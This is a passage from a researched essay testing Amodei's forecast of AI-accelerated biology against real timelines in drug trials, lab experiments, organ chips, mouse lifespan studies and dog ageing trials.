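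Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, went from the start of Phase I to approval in about 2.8 years. Amgen began the trial in 2018 in patients whose tumours carried a particular mutation. When some tumours shrank, it expanded the same trial instead of starting a new one. Tumours shrank substantially in about 36% of patients, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in May 2021 after a review of about five months. Accelerated approval postponed part of the work, because Amgen still had to confirm that patients benefited. In December 2023 the FDA declined to grant full approval and asked for another trial.

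The cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor is perhaps more encouraging for AI scenarios. As part of a three-drug combination, it spent 1,043 days in development and won ordinary approval. Its maker, Vertex, already had three drugs for the disease, each of which had spent more than 2,000 days in development. By the fourth, the company knew the biology, the patients and what the FDA wanted. If AI could give every company that much knowledge of its disease at the start, development times might fall by half. But Vertex gained much of its knowledge from the earlier trials.

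### COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from genetic sequence to authorisation in just over eleven months.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives an injection | 63 |
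| 27 July | Phase III begins | 133 |
| 16 November | First Phase III result: 90 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group | 112 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 32 |

(The FDA had authorised the similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a week earlier.)

Designing the vaccine took two days, so a more intelligent designer could have saved at most two of the 342 days. The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped steps they normally take in turn. The trials were also faster because the infection was common and fast-acting, and because the vaccine's effect was so large that fewer than 100 cases were enough to detect it.

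Amodei's proposed two months presumably start at the first injection, because the nine months he gives for the actual process match the time from first injection to authorisation.

A trial lasting eight and a half weeks could plausibly have been long enough to show the benefit alone of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna gave two doses four weeks apart and began counting cases two weeks after the second, which would have left two and a half weeks for counting. About 0.5% of the 15,000 people in the placebo group fell ill each month, so there would have been around 40 placebo cases in that time, enough to recognise a vaccine that prevents more than 90% of cases.

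Finishing the trials of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in two months would have required giving it to 15,000 people on the first day, before anyone had tested it in humans. Phase I began with 45 volunteers and tested three dose levels. Three of the 14 people on the highest dose had severe side effects, and Moderna chose a lower one. The FDA later asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose, which by itself would have made a two-month total impossible.

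A regulator could instead have relied on antibody measurements from the first volunteers, which were available by May, but nobody yet knew what antibody level protected people. With hospitals full, it might have been right to take that risk, and the vaccines did work. However, the months saved would have come from accepting weaker evidence, which a government could do with or without AI. An authorised vaccine also still needs factories to produce it in quantity.

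### The treatment of KJ Muldoon

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which meant his liver lacked a working enzyme for clearing ammonia. Ammonia can quickly damage the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. In February 2025, when he was about six months old, doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gave him a gene-editing treatment made only for him.

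Genetic tests identified KJ's mutations within days of his birth. Researchers put one of them into cells in a dish and looked for an editing molecule that would correct it. They tested the best candidate in mice that carried the same mutation and checked its safety in monkeys, while manufacturers prepared a batch for KJ. The FDA gave permission a week after the doctors applied. KJ received a low first dose, then two larger ones in March and April. By May, when the team published its report, he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines.

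The six months from diagnosis to treatment covered steps that often take years. This was possible partly because the disease had a single known cause, in an organ that existing delivery particles reach easily. The editing technology already existed, so the team mainly had to adapt it to one mutation. Without treatment KJ faced brain damage, death or a liver transplant, which made a poorly tested therapy a reasonable risk. The team also didn't have to recruit participants or wait for results from a control group.

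The result is harder to interpret without a control group. The doctors did not biopsy his liver to see how many cells they had corrected, because that would have been too dangerous. They also need years of follow-up to learn whether the benefit lasts and whether the editing caused any harm. Similar treatments could come quickly for other liver diseases caused by a single mutation, but heart disease and most cases of Alzheimer's have no single mutation to correct.

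### Drugs discovered with AI

In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth introduces a 2024 analysis that was the first broad count of AI-discovered drugs in trials. It found that 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry average, and about 40% in Phase II, which is close to average. Only ten drugs had finished Phase II, and four had succeeded, so the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

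IQVIA's newer data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026) reports that among small companies, 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, substantially more than at comparable companies without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, which suggests that AI companies weren't simply pushing weak drugs through Phase I. Too few programmes had reached the end of Phase III for a useful comparison. The number of programmes overall was fairly small.

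This pattern may arise because AI helps chemists design molecules with good properties, which is much of what a drug needs to pass Phase I, while success in Phase II depends more on the biology of the disease. If AI raised the Phase I success rate from BIO's average of 52% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9% to about 11%. Companies would then need about nine candidates per approval instead of thirteen. That would be useful, but the failures avoided would be those in Phase I, which are the cheapest and quickest.

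According to Primack and Rychlewski, the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* perspective article *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs meet the same obstacle in Phase II as other drugs. Its supplement distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, from finding a drug, which must meet many more requirements. As an example of how data can mislead, it describes a search for chemical features typical of bitter compounds that picked out pieces of sugar rings. The rings were a poor explanation of the bitterness, because many bitter compounds come from plants and other natural sources and happen to carry sugars.

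Some drugs have failed. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics dropped a drug for the nerve disease ALS after Phase I, and that Recursion cut back its programme after disappointing results. Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, an existing drug for which its AI found a new use. In patients with an inherited disease that fills the bowel with precancerous growths, the drug reduced the growths by a median of 43% in three months.

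As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. The FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo.

People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, would not call a compound that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". The target was also already known, so approval would be good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but little evidence that AI can work out the cause of a disease.

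Rentosertib is a better test of that, because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In its Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20 on placebo. This is promising in a disease where lung function normally declines, but fewer than 20 people took the top dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

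The first volunteers took rentosertib in late 2021. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. The drug would then have spent about eight or nine years in human testing and review, about as long as the median drug in Brown and colleagues' study.

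## Laboratory experiments: cells, organoids and safety tests in animals

Research in cells and animals comes before human testing and commonly adds several years. Much of it is short experiments, so AI has a better chance of saving time here than in human trials. But a few of these studies take months or years.

### How long cells, organoids and mice take

Most laboratory biology involves growing something. The bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while human cells divide about once a day, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay. At those rates, one bacterium can become a million in under seven hours, but one human cell needs about 20 days.

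Biologists often study a gene by editing it in a line of human cells, a process that usually takes one to three months. The editing molecules act within a few days, but they make the right change in only some of the cells. The biologists then have to separate the cells, grow each one into a colony, read each colony's DNA and expand the colonies with the correct edit.

Organoids take longer if their cells have to specialise as well as multiply. Gut organoids from a patient's biopsy can be ready in a week or two, because the biopsy already contains gut stem cells. Organoids that start from embryo-like stem cells develop at roughly the pace of an embryo. Human retinal organoids take about half a year to form mature light-sensing cells, and brain organoids take about nine months to start resembling a newborn's brain.

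Mouse experiments are slow for a similar reason. Researchers can edit a mouse embryo in a day, but the first edited animals often carry the change in only some of their cells. To get mice with two altered copies of a gene, researchers usually breed these animals with ordinary mice and then breed the offspring with one another. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and a pup can breed at about seven weeks, so the three pregnancies and two generations of growth take about 23 weeks. If the disease appears only in middle-aged mice, the experiment takes about a year longer.

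### Safety studies in animals

Regulators normally ask for repeat-dose studies, in which animals receive the drug regularly and pathologists then examine their organs. Companies usually test one rodent, often the rat, and one larger animal, often the dog or a monkey. A two-week human trial needs two weeks of dosing in animals, and a three-month trial needs three months. For trials longer than six months, the standard is six months in the rodent and nine in the other species. Examining the organs and writing the report add some months.

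A drug that people will take for six months or more must usually also be tested to see whether it causes cancer. In the standard test, rats receive the drug for two years, most of their natural life, because tumours can take that long to appear.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* divides once | 20 minutes |
| A human cell divides once | About a day |
| Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells | Up to a week |
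| Editing a human cell line and expanding it | 1 to 3 months |
| Growing organoids | 1 to 2 weeks (gut, from a biopsy) to 6 months or more (human retina or brain) |
| Breeding mice with two altered copies of a gene | 5 months or more |
| Repeat-dose study to support a long human trial | 6 months in rodents, 9 months in dogs or monkeys |
| Cancer test in rats | 2 years |

The long studies delay a drug less than their lengths in the table would imply, because companies can run them alongside human trials. Only the short ones have to finish before the first human dose. When a drug spends eight years in trials, a two-year rat study run in parallel causes no delay. But if human trials took about a year, as Amodei's essay suggests they could, the rat study would take twice as long as the trials.

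A regulator could then let the company sell the drug before finishing the cancer test, as already happens with some drugs for serious diseases. It could also waive the test. According to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a review of other evidence can sometimes replace cancer studies that would use more than 1,000 animals per product. Either choice is easier to justify for a drug that cures a deadly disease than for an anti-ageing pill.

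### What automation can save

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the next experiment from the results so far, software turns the choice into instructions, and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this cycle and warns that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. Such a laboratory can run overnight, reduce manual handling and avoid badly chosen experiments.

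In one of the largest tests so far, Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a glowing protein more cheaply with an extract of broken-up bacteria, which can produce proteins without living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, and the robots mixed them, kept them warm and measured how much protein each one made. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes. The cheapest made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698.

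It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Halfway through, the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the result it was meant to beat. Costs fell sharply in the next round. People also wrote the robots' programs and prepared and loaded the chemicals. When the researchers tried one of the good recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test.

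The timing supports Amodei's view that much of the delay in laboratories is avoidable. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours of incubation per round. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so incubation accounted for only about 4% of the time. If everything else had been instant, all six rounds could have finished in five days. Even this laboratory had queues, and when it was busy some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. OpenAI also notes that the cost of chemicals becomes the main constraint once robots run thousands of reactions.

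Robots can also test many ideas at the same time. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a Swedish and British system that produced 1,933 testable predictions about yeast. Each test needs about 20 hours of growth. Running them all one at a time would take more than four years, but with enough equipment they could be run together in about a day. The researchers tested only some of the predictions, and not all of those were right. The system predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast more sensitive to high levels of sugar, but lysine protected it.

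AI and robots can save less time on experiments that build on one another when the cells grow slowly. In *BioMARS 2.0*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI and robots to grow retinal organoids from mouse stem cells. The AI varied six conditions, such as the number of cells and the dose of a growth factor. It tested ten combinations in each of three rounds and used photographs from day four to choose the next ten. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.435 to 0.752 and then 0.923. The AI did better than a conventional search algorithm in the second and third rounds, although the researchers ran each method only once.

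The score measures how closely a photograph resembles organoids that experts had judged successful, not whether the retina works. Three rounds with a four-day wait take at least 12 days. They would have taken six weeks if the researchers had waited until day 14, when they test drugs on their organoids, and about 18 months with human organoids and mature light-sensing cells. The early photograph therefore saves far more time than the robots do, but only if it predicts how the organoid will turn out, and checking that requires running the slow experiment.

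AI is also taking over the programming that Ginkgo's staff did by hand. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. Finding out why an experiment failed may be harder to automate. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to notice an oily residue in the dish.

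### Proposals for faster biology

McCarty wants to speed up bacterial growth. Researchers could breed faster strains of *E. coli*, or shorten its DNA so that it takes less time to copy. They could also switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Bacteria that grew twice as fast, or a way to copy DNA without living cells, might save a day or two in each experiment that needs new DNA.

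He also wants cheaper materials. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020, and a single human gene still costs several hundred dollars. Another hundredfold cut would let laboratories test many more designs at once. He would also like better tools for following the same living cell over time, since most methods capture only a single moment.

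These proposals would help most where biology is already fast. Saving two days on a two-month cell-editing job shortens it by about 3%. McCarty says a 10% improvement in a common method could save American researchers millions of hours a year. That is probably true, but the savings would be spread across more than 500,000 researchers, and each project would finish only slightly sooner. Making human cells divide faster is riskier, because the cells may stop behaving like the tissue researchers want to study.

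### Organoids and organ chips instead of animals

Tests on human tissue could be more accurate than animal tests, as well as faster. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, which had caused no harm in monkeys at doses up to 500 times higher. Within minutes their immune systems reacted so violently that several organs failed. According to the FDA, the antibody's target works differently in monkeys, and laboratory tests on human immune cells can now predict such reactions. However, a study the FDA cites found that tests on whole blood predicted this reaction poorly.

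Organoids work well when a disease has a simple effect on one kind of cell. Dutch doctors, for example, grow gut organoids from people with rare forms of cystic fibrosis and add a drug. If the drug restores the faulty salt channel, the organoids swell within hours.

An **organ chip** adds flowing liquid and a more controlled arrangement of cells. The best-tested one copies part of the liver. It is made of clear, flexible plastic and has two tiny channels, one above the other, separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in the upper channel. The lower channel holds the liver's immune cells, its supporting cells and cells from the lining of its blood vessels. Liquid carries the drug through the channels, and researchers look for damaged cells, falling production of the protein albumin and leaks of a liver enzyme.

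Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on 870 of these chips. The drugs' effects on the liver were already known, but the people dosing the chips and analysing the results did not know which drug was which. The chips detected 87% of the harmful drugs (sensitivity) and cleared 100% of the harmless ones (specificity). Preparing the chips took six days and dosing took eight, so one round lasted about two weeks.

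This is a strong result, because dangerous drugs had passed the usual tests and reached patients. But only three of the 27 drugs had no record of liver injury, and two were in the mildest category of harm, so the perfect specificity is based on only a few drugs. Even five correct classifications out of five would be compatible with a true specificity of only about 50%. Several of the researchers worked for Emulate, which sells the chip.

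The eight days of dosing are a more serious limit. One of the 27 drugs, fialuridine, caused liver failure in seven of 15 patients in a 1993 trial, and five of them died. The damage appeared only after about two to three months of treatment. A chip can reveal that kind of harm only if an early sign appears within days.

Emulate has sent the FDA its evidence on the liver chip for the final stage of a programme that decides whether drug developers can rely on a new method for a stated purpose. In April 2026 the FDA was considering more than 16 methods in this programme, including other liver devices, and developers were working on chips for the kidney and for pregnancy. Ewart and colleagues published their study in December 2022, so by April 2026 the liver chip had spent more than three years getting from a good published result to the last stage of approval. AI could speed up the analysis and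 paperwork, but Ewart and colleagues point out that confirming a model's predictions in patients takes considerable time.

A single chip also leaves out most of the body. The liver may turn a harmless drug into a substance that damages the heart, which a heart chip would miss. Researchers can connect several chips, but the combined system still lacks most of the immune system, the hormones and the brain's control of the other organs. Organoids usually have no working blood vessels, so large ones starve at the centre. Turning an old person's skin cells into stem cells erases many signs of age, so organoids made from those stem cells are young tissue, which limits their use as models of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers can add mutations from rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's and see protein clumps within months, but a drug that prevents those clumps may not help someone whose disease developed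 over 20 years.

### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2025), a plan to replace animal safety tests step by step. The agency aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) from NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments. The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs that each bind to one target. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys or other primates, which can cost $50,000 each.

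Draft guidance from December 2025 offers the clearest saving in time. For many antibodies, companies would no longer need a six-month primate study if they had a three-month study and a good assessment of the remaining risks. Some drugs would need only a short primate study, or none. Cutting three months would save about 3% of the nine years that the FDA gives for developing an antibody, but it may save no time when the longer study would have run alongside a human trial.

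On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) also changed the wording of its regulations from "animal tests" to "nonclinical tests", to avoid implying that it accepts only animal data. The new rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. The FDA released a database of 25 examples of other methods in use along with the rule.

The FDA has validated alternatives to animal tests for a few questions, such as whether a drug causes skin allergies. It has none for harm to a developing fetus or for harm that builds up over long use, which is a particular problem for preventive drugs.

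The FDA argues for change by citing the high failure rate of drugs in human trials. That rate makes animal tests look worse than they are, because it excludes dangerous drugs that animal studies stopped before human trials and includes drugs that were safe but didn't work. A better liver test would spare companies some expensive failures, and Ewart and colleagues estimate that liver chips could be worth $3 billion a year to the industry. But a liver test wouldn't catch the many drugs that fail because they act on the wrong target. Researchers need a laboratory model that reproduces the disease to catch those earlier.

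## Lifespan experiments in mice and dogs

Ageing affects the whole body, most of which organoids and organ chips leave out. A drug might protect the liver and still shorten life, so researchers who want to slow ageing give drugs to whole animals and wait for them to die. Lifespan is a crude measure, but it includes every effect of the drug, even harms that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have no proven way to measure the speed of ageing directly, which *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes as an obstacle for the whole field.

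Mice are the fastest-ageing mammals that laboratories keep in large numbers, and they usually live two to three years. Mice of some strains die much sooner. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* gives a median lifespan of 251 days for female AKR/J mice. But these mice are prone to leukaemia, so a drug that extended their lives might only be preventing leukaemia.

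### The Interventions Testing Program

The most reliable results come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has supported since 2004. Scientists propose compounds each year, reviewers choose a few, and three sites test them at the same time: the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. The program publishes every result, including the failures.

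The program's mice descend from four inbred strains, crossed so that every animal is genetically different. This makes it less likely that a drug extends lifespan only by correcting a weakness of one strain. According to the Jackson Laboratory, the standard plan gives each site 44 males and 36 females per drug, and twice as many untreated controls. The extra males allow for losses from fighting. With three sites, the program has an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one site produces no data that year.

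*Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest results, from mice that entered the program in 2021. Among untreated mice, half the males had died by 794 days and half the females by 870. By about 1,070 days, nearly three years, 90% had died.

A scientist proposing a new drug waits longer than that. The Nathan Shock Centers' *Call for Proposals for Compounds* set a deadline of February 2026 for drugs that would enter the study in 2027. Results from the 2021 mice were published in September 2025. At the same pace, a drug proposed in early 2026 might have a published result in late 2031, about five and a half years later.

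### Which drugs work

The table shows changes in median lifespan for some of the program's successes.

| Drug | Age at start | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin (suppresses the immune system after transplants) | 9 months | +23% | +26% |
| Acarbose (a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch) | 4 months | +22% | +5% |
| 17-alpha-estradiol (a weakly feminising relative of oestrogen) | 10 months | +19% | No clear change |
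| Canagliflozin (a diabetes drug) | 7 months | +14% | No clear change |
| Canagliflozin | 16 months | About +15% | −6% |
| Halofuginone (mimics a shortage of an amino acid) | 7 months | +9% | No clear change |
| Mitoglitazone (makes the body more sensitive to insulin) | 7 months | +9% | No clear change |
| Epicatechin (a compound in cocoa) | 7 months | +5% | No clear change |

Most of the drugs help only males, and nobody knows why. Dose may partly explain the difference for canagliflozin, because old females had about three times as much of it in their blood as old males. *End-of-life pathology in UM-HET3 mice treated with 16 α‑hydroxyestradiol or late‑start canagliflozin* reports that 16α‑hydroxyestradiol, a relative of oestrogen, lengthened male lives by about 15% and shortened female lives by 7%.

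The last three drugs in the table are the new ones from the 2021 mice. Halofuginone has the strongest evidence of the three. The researchers tested six drugs in both sexes and did not adjust for the twelve comparisons. Even if none of the drugs worked, there would be an almost one in two chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold. Halofuginone would still pass after a strict correction, but mitoglitazone and epicatechin would not.

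The other three drugs in that group failed, although forskolin came close, with a gain of 8% in males that could have been luck. The program had earlier failed to confirm other laboratories' reports that metformin, nicotinamide riboside and alpha-ketoglutarate lengthen the lives of mice. By Strong and colleagues' count, 14 of the 60 agents tested before 2021 worked in at least one sex. The new results bring the total to 17 of 66, or about a quarter. According to Austad and colleagues, only about 15% work at the first dose tried. Experts proposed these drugs and reviewers selected them, so there is plenty of room for an AI to choose better.

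About 80% of the program's mice die of cancer, so a drug might extend their lives by preventing tumours without slowing ageing. Tumour prevention is unlikely to fully explain rapamycin's effect on lifespan. At 22 months, nine of the ten kinds of age-related damage researchers examined were less common in treated mice than in untreated mice. The difference was statistically significant for five, including damage to the heart, liver and tendons.

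Drug combinations have produced the largest gains. Rapamycin with acarbose extended male lifespan by 29%, significantly more than the same dose of rapamycin alone. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) lists a 2025 study from outside the program that combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib. Lifespan increased by 27% in males and 35% in females, compared with about 17% for rapamycin alone. Also outside the program, an antibody against the inflammatory protein IL-11 extended lifespan by 22.5% in males and 25% in females that began treatment in middle age (Fortune, 2024).

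Comparing percentage gains in lifespan across laboratories can mislead, because the gains depend on how long the untreated mice live. The largest gain for rapamycin in Lamming's table is 43%, in males whose untreated controls had a median lifespan of only 509 days. The treated males therefore had a median lifespan of about 728 days, less than the 794 days of the Testing Program's untreated males. The strains were different, but a large percentage gain can be partly due to unhealthy control mice.

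### Amodei's claim about rats

Amodei supports his forecast of a doubled human lifespan partly by writing that existing drugs "increase maximum lifespan in rats by 25-50% with limited ill effects". He does not name the drugs.

Maximum lifespan is a harder test than median lifespan. According to Scientific American, an antibiotic can raise average lifespan by preventing early deaths without affecting ageing, so researchers also look at the longest-lived tenth of the animals. The gains are smaller on that measure. *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan* reports increases of 9% for male mice given canagliflozin, and 9% for males and 12% for females given rapamycin continuously from 20 months of age.

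Amodei's claim is roughly right if it means median lifespan in mice given the best drugs or combinations. The evidence for maximum lifespan in rats is poor. Some old rat studies reported gains of that size, notably a 1988 Hungarian study of the Parkinson's drug deprenyl, but later studies found much smaller effects or none. Eating much less can extend rodents' lives by a similar amount, and some mutations that stunt growth lengthen mouse lives by more than 40%, but neither is a drug. The combination of rapamycin and trametinib may now be the best support for Amodei's figure, although the three-site program has not yet tested it.

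"Limited ill effects" also understates the drug's risks. In people, rapamycin can weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar and blood fats. Laboratory mice are largely protected from infection, so a drug that weakens their immune systems may do them little harm.

### Faster tests and what they miss

A laboratory with a stock of 20-month-old mice can finish a lifespan test in about a year and a half. The program first showed that rapamycin worked in mice of that age, which surprised many biologists, who had assumed that treatment had to start before the damage built up. Austad and colleagues say that a midlife start gives essentially the full benefit. But in Lamming's figures, males that started the highest dose at 20 months gained 11% and females 15%, about half as much as mice that started at nine months. By the usual formula, detecting an effect half as large means waiting for about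 four times as many deaths. A late start would also miss any drug that has to act early in life. Such effects exist, since six weeks of growth hormone in infancy cancels the long life of one kind of dwarf mouse.

Researchers could save about seven to nine months by ending the study when half the control mice have died. But epicatechin and halofuginone had no effect on male survival until after midlife, so an early analysis might have missed their effects. It might also have overstated the benefit of mitoglitazone, which faded with age. Mitoglitazone raised median lifespan as much as halofuginone did but did not clearly help the oldest mice.

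Austad and colleagues want to replace many lifespan studies with "aging rate indicators", changes in the body that appear in many kinds of long-lived mice. They compare an indicator to a car's speedometer, whereas most tests of biological age are more like an odometer. Mice would take a drug from four to twelve months of age, and researchers would then measure proteins in their fat, muscle, liver and brain. If this worked, it would be about four times as fast as a full lifespan study and cost about a twentieth as much.

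In one test of the idea, researchers trained a machine-learning program on blood samples from mice on four life-extending treatments, then used it to predict the effect of a fifth. They left out each of the five treatments in turn, and the program correctly predicted longer life in males every time. It is not yet known whether the program can recognise drugs that don't work, which is mostly what a screening test would have to do. Most of the evidence for the indicators comes from one laboratory group. AI could help to find better indicators, but it has few examples to learn from, since only a small number of drugs reliably lengthen life in mice and none is known to slow ageing in people.

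The roundworm *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks and ages roughly 50 times as fast as a mouse. One project proposes to test a million treatments on worms within a few years for less than $5 million. In mice, $5 million would pay for 50 lifespan studies at $100,000 each, the lowest price Austad and colleagues give.

Rapamycin extends life in worms, flies and mice, so experiments in worms can help identify useful drugs. But acarbose acts on digestion in a way that has no clear parallel in worms. Most worms are also hermaphrodites, so experiments on them could not have shown that so many drugs help only males. An adult worm's cells no longer divide, except those that make eggs and sperm, so worms are a poor model of cancer, the main cause of death in laboratory mice. Dichloroacetate, one of the 2021 failures, had extended life in both worms and flies. Austad and colleagues say there is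 too little data to estimate how often a success in worms carries over to mice. ScienceBlog describes one comparison in which results in simple animals and in mammals had a correlation of only 0.28, too weak to rule out chance.

The African turquoise killifish lives in ponds that dry up every year and usually survives only four to six months in the laboratory. Unlike a worm, it has a backbone, heart, liver and immune system that resemble ours in many ways. It may be a useful step between worms and mice, but it is cold-blooded, and researchers have tested far fewer drugs in it.

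### How many rounds fit into a decade

The table shows how many complete rounds would fit into the periods in Amodei's forecast if each study could start only after the previous one had produced results.

| Type of study | Time per round | Rounds in 5 years | Rounds in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Program today, from proposal to publication | 5.5 years | 0 | 1 |
| Full mouse lifespan, with no other delays | 3 to 4 years | 1 | 2 or 3 |
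| Mice from birth, stopping when half the controls have died | 2.4 years | 2 | 4 |
| Treatment from 20 months, with old mice in stock | 1.5 years | 3 | 6 |
| Early indicators, with four-month-old mice in stock | 8 months | 7 | 15 |
| Worms | About 1 month | 60 | 120 |

Better organisation could cut about two years from each round of the current program. Further savings would require a different kind of study. Among the mouse studies, the early indicators would help most, but researchers would first have to check them against full lifespans, which would take three or four of the ten years if they used new drugs. Tissue samples that the program has kept from treated mice since 2015 could shorten that check.

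Amodei's best answer to this table is that much of the work could run in parallel. About 15 single drugs have now lengthened life in the program, which makes 105 possible pairs. At $100,000 to $300,000 per study, testing every pair at once would cost about $10 million to $32 million, a small sum for an AI company, and take three to four years. An AI that chose well could also find an excellent drug in the first round. But extending a mouse's life by 30% would still be far from doubling a person's, and if the first drugs weren't good enough, each attempt to improve on them would take another round.

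### Trials in pet dogs

Pet dogs live in human homes, develop many of the same diseases in old age as people do, and often get good medical care. They also age several times faster than people. The Dog Aging Project, a research group led from several American universities, is testing rapamycin in pet dogs in a trial called TRIAD (Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs).

The researchers plan to enrol 580 healthy dogs. According to the Colorado Veterinary Medical Association's *Can Rapamycin Slow Aging in Dogs?*, the dogs must be at least seven years old, weigh between 44 and 120 pounds and be neutered. Each dog is randomly assigned rapamycin or a placebo, and neither the owners nor the vets know which. A grant summary, *Testing a drug to help aging dogs live longer and healthier lives*, describes one year of weekly doses followed by two years of monitoring. The main outcome is lifespan, and the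 researchers also measure heart function and cognition. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan.

Recruitment has been slow. *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan* (Nagy, 2026) reports that the researchers had screened 252 dogs and enrolled 158 by 2025. According to the Dog Aging Project's *TRIAD Tails* (2025), the first dogs had completed their three years by October 2025, but the trial was still enrolling. Even if the last dog joined at the end of 2026, it would not finish until the end of 2029.

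A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the dogs take rapamycin for only one year and a longer course might still work. The closest test in mice is probably one that gave the drug for three months, starting at 20 months of age. Males lived 11% longer, but females had no clear benefit.

The Dog Aging Project also follows nearly 55,000 dogs without giving them any drug. Texas A&M Stories' *Dog Aging Project expands search for clues to healthier aging* (2026) reports about $29 million in new federal funding for the next five years of that work. The work may suggest why some dogs age well, but researchers would still need trials to show that a treatment helps.

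The company Loyal has moved faster with LOY-002, a drug meant to correct age-related changes in metabolism. Its trial, STAY, compares the drug with a placebo in 1,300 dogs and was fully enrolled by January 2026, according to McKenzie's *One step closer to a dog longevity drug*. The first dog took the drug in December 2023, and Loyal expected the trial to last about four years, so the main results may come around the end of 2027. Loyal may be able to sell the drug before then through conditional approval.

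Congress created this route in 2004 for drugs for less common animal species and rare uses, and widened it in 2018 to cover serious conditions and unmet needs, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. A company must meet the full standard for safety and manufacturing, but it doesn't yet need "substantial evidence" that the drug works, only a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness". The approval lasts one year, and the company can renew it four times. If the company hasn't won full approval after five years, it can no longer sell the drug.

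The FDA accepted Loyal's case for a reasonable expectation of effectiveness in February 2025 and its safety data in December. Loyal had hoped to complete the safety and manufacturing requirements by the end of 2025, but it was still working on manufacturing in January 2026. Neither FDA decision established that LOY-002 lengthens dogs' lives, which STAY is meant to test. Conditional approval can therefore bring a drug to dogs sooner, but it does not reduce the time needed to learn whether the drug helps them live longer.

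### From mice to longer-lived animals

Nobody yet knows how well lifespan gains in mice predict gains in longer-lived species, because so few treatments have been properly tested in both. Eating less, the treatment with the longest record, lengthens life in many kinds of mice and rats and seems to work in dogs. The Purina Institute's *25 Years Later, Landmark Purina Life Span Study Still Shapes Healthy Weight* (2026) commemorates a study that followed 48 Labradors for their whole lives. Those that ate 25% less than their littermates lived nearly two years longer, a gain of about 16%.

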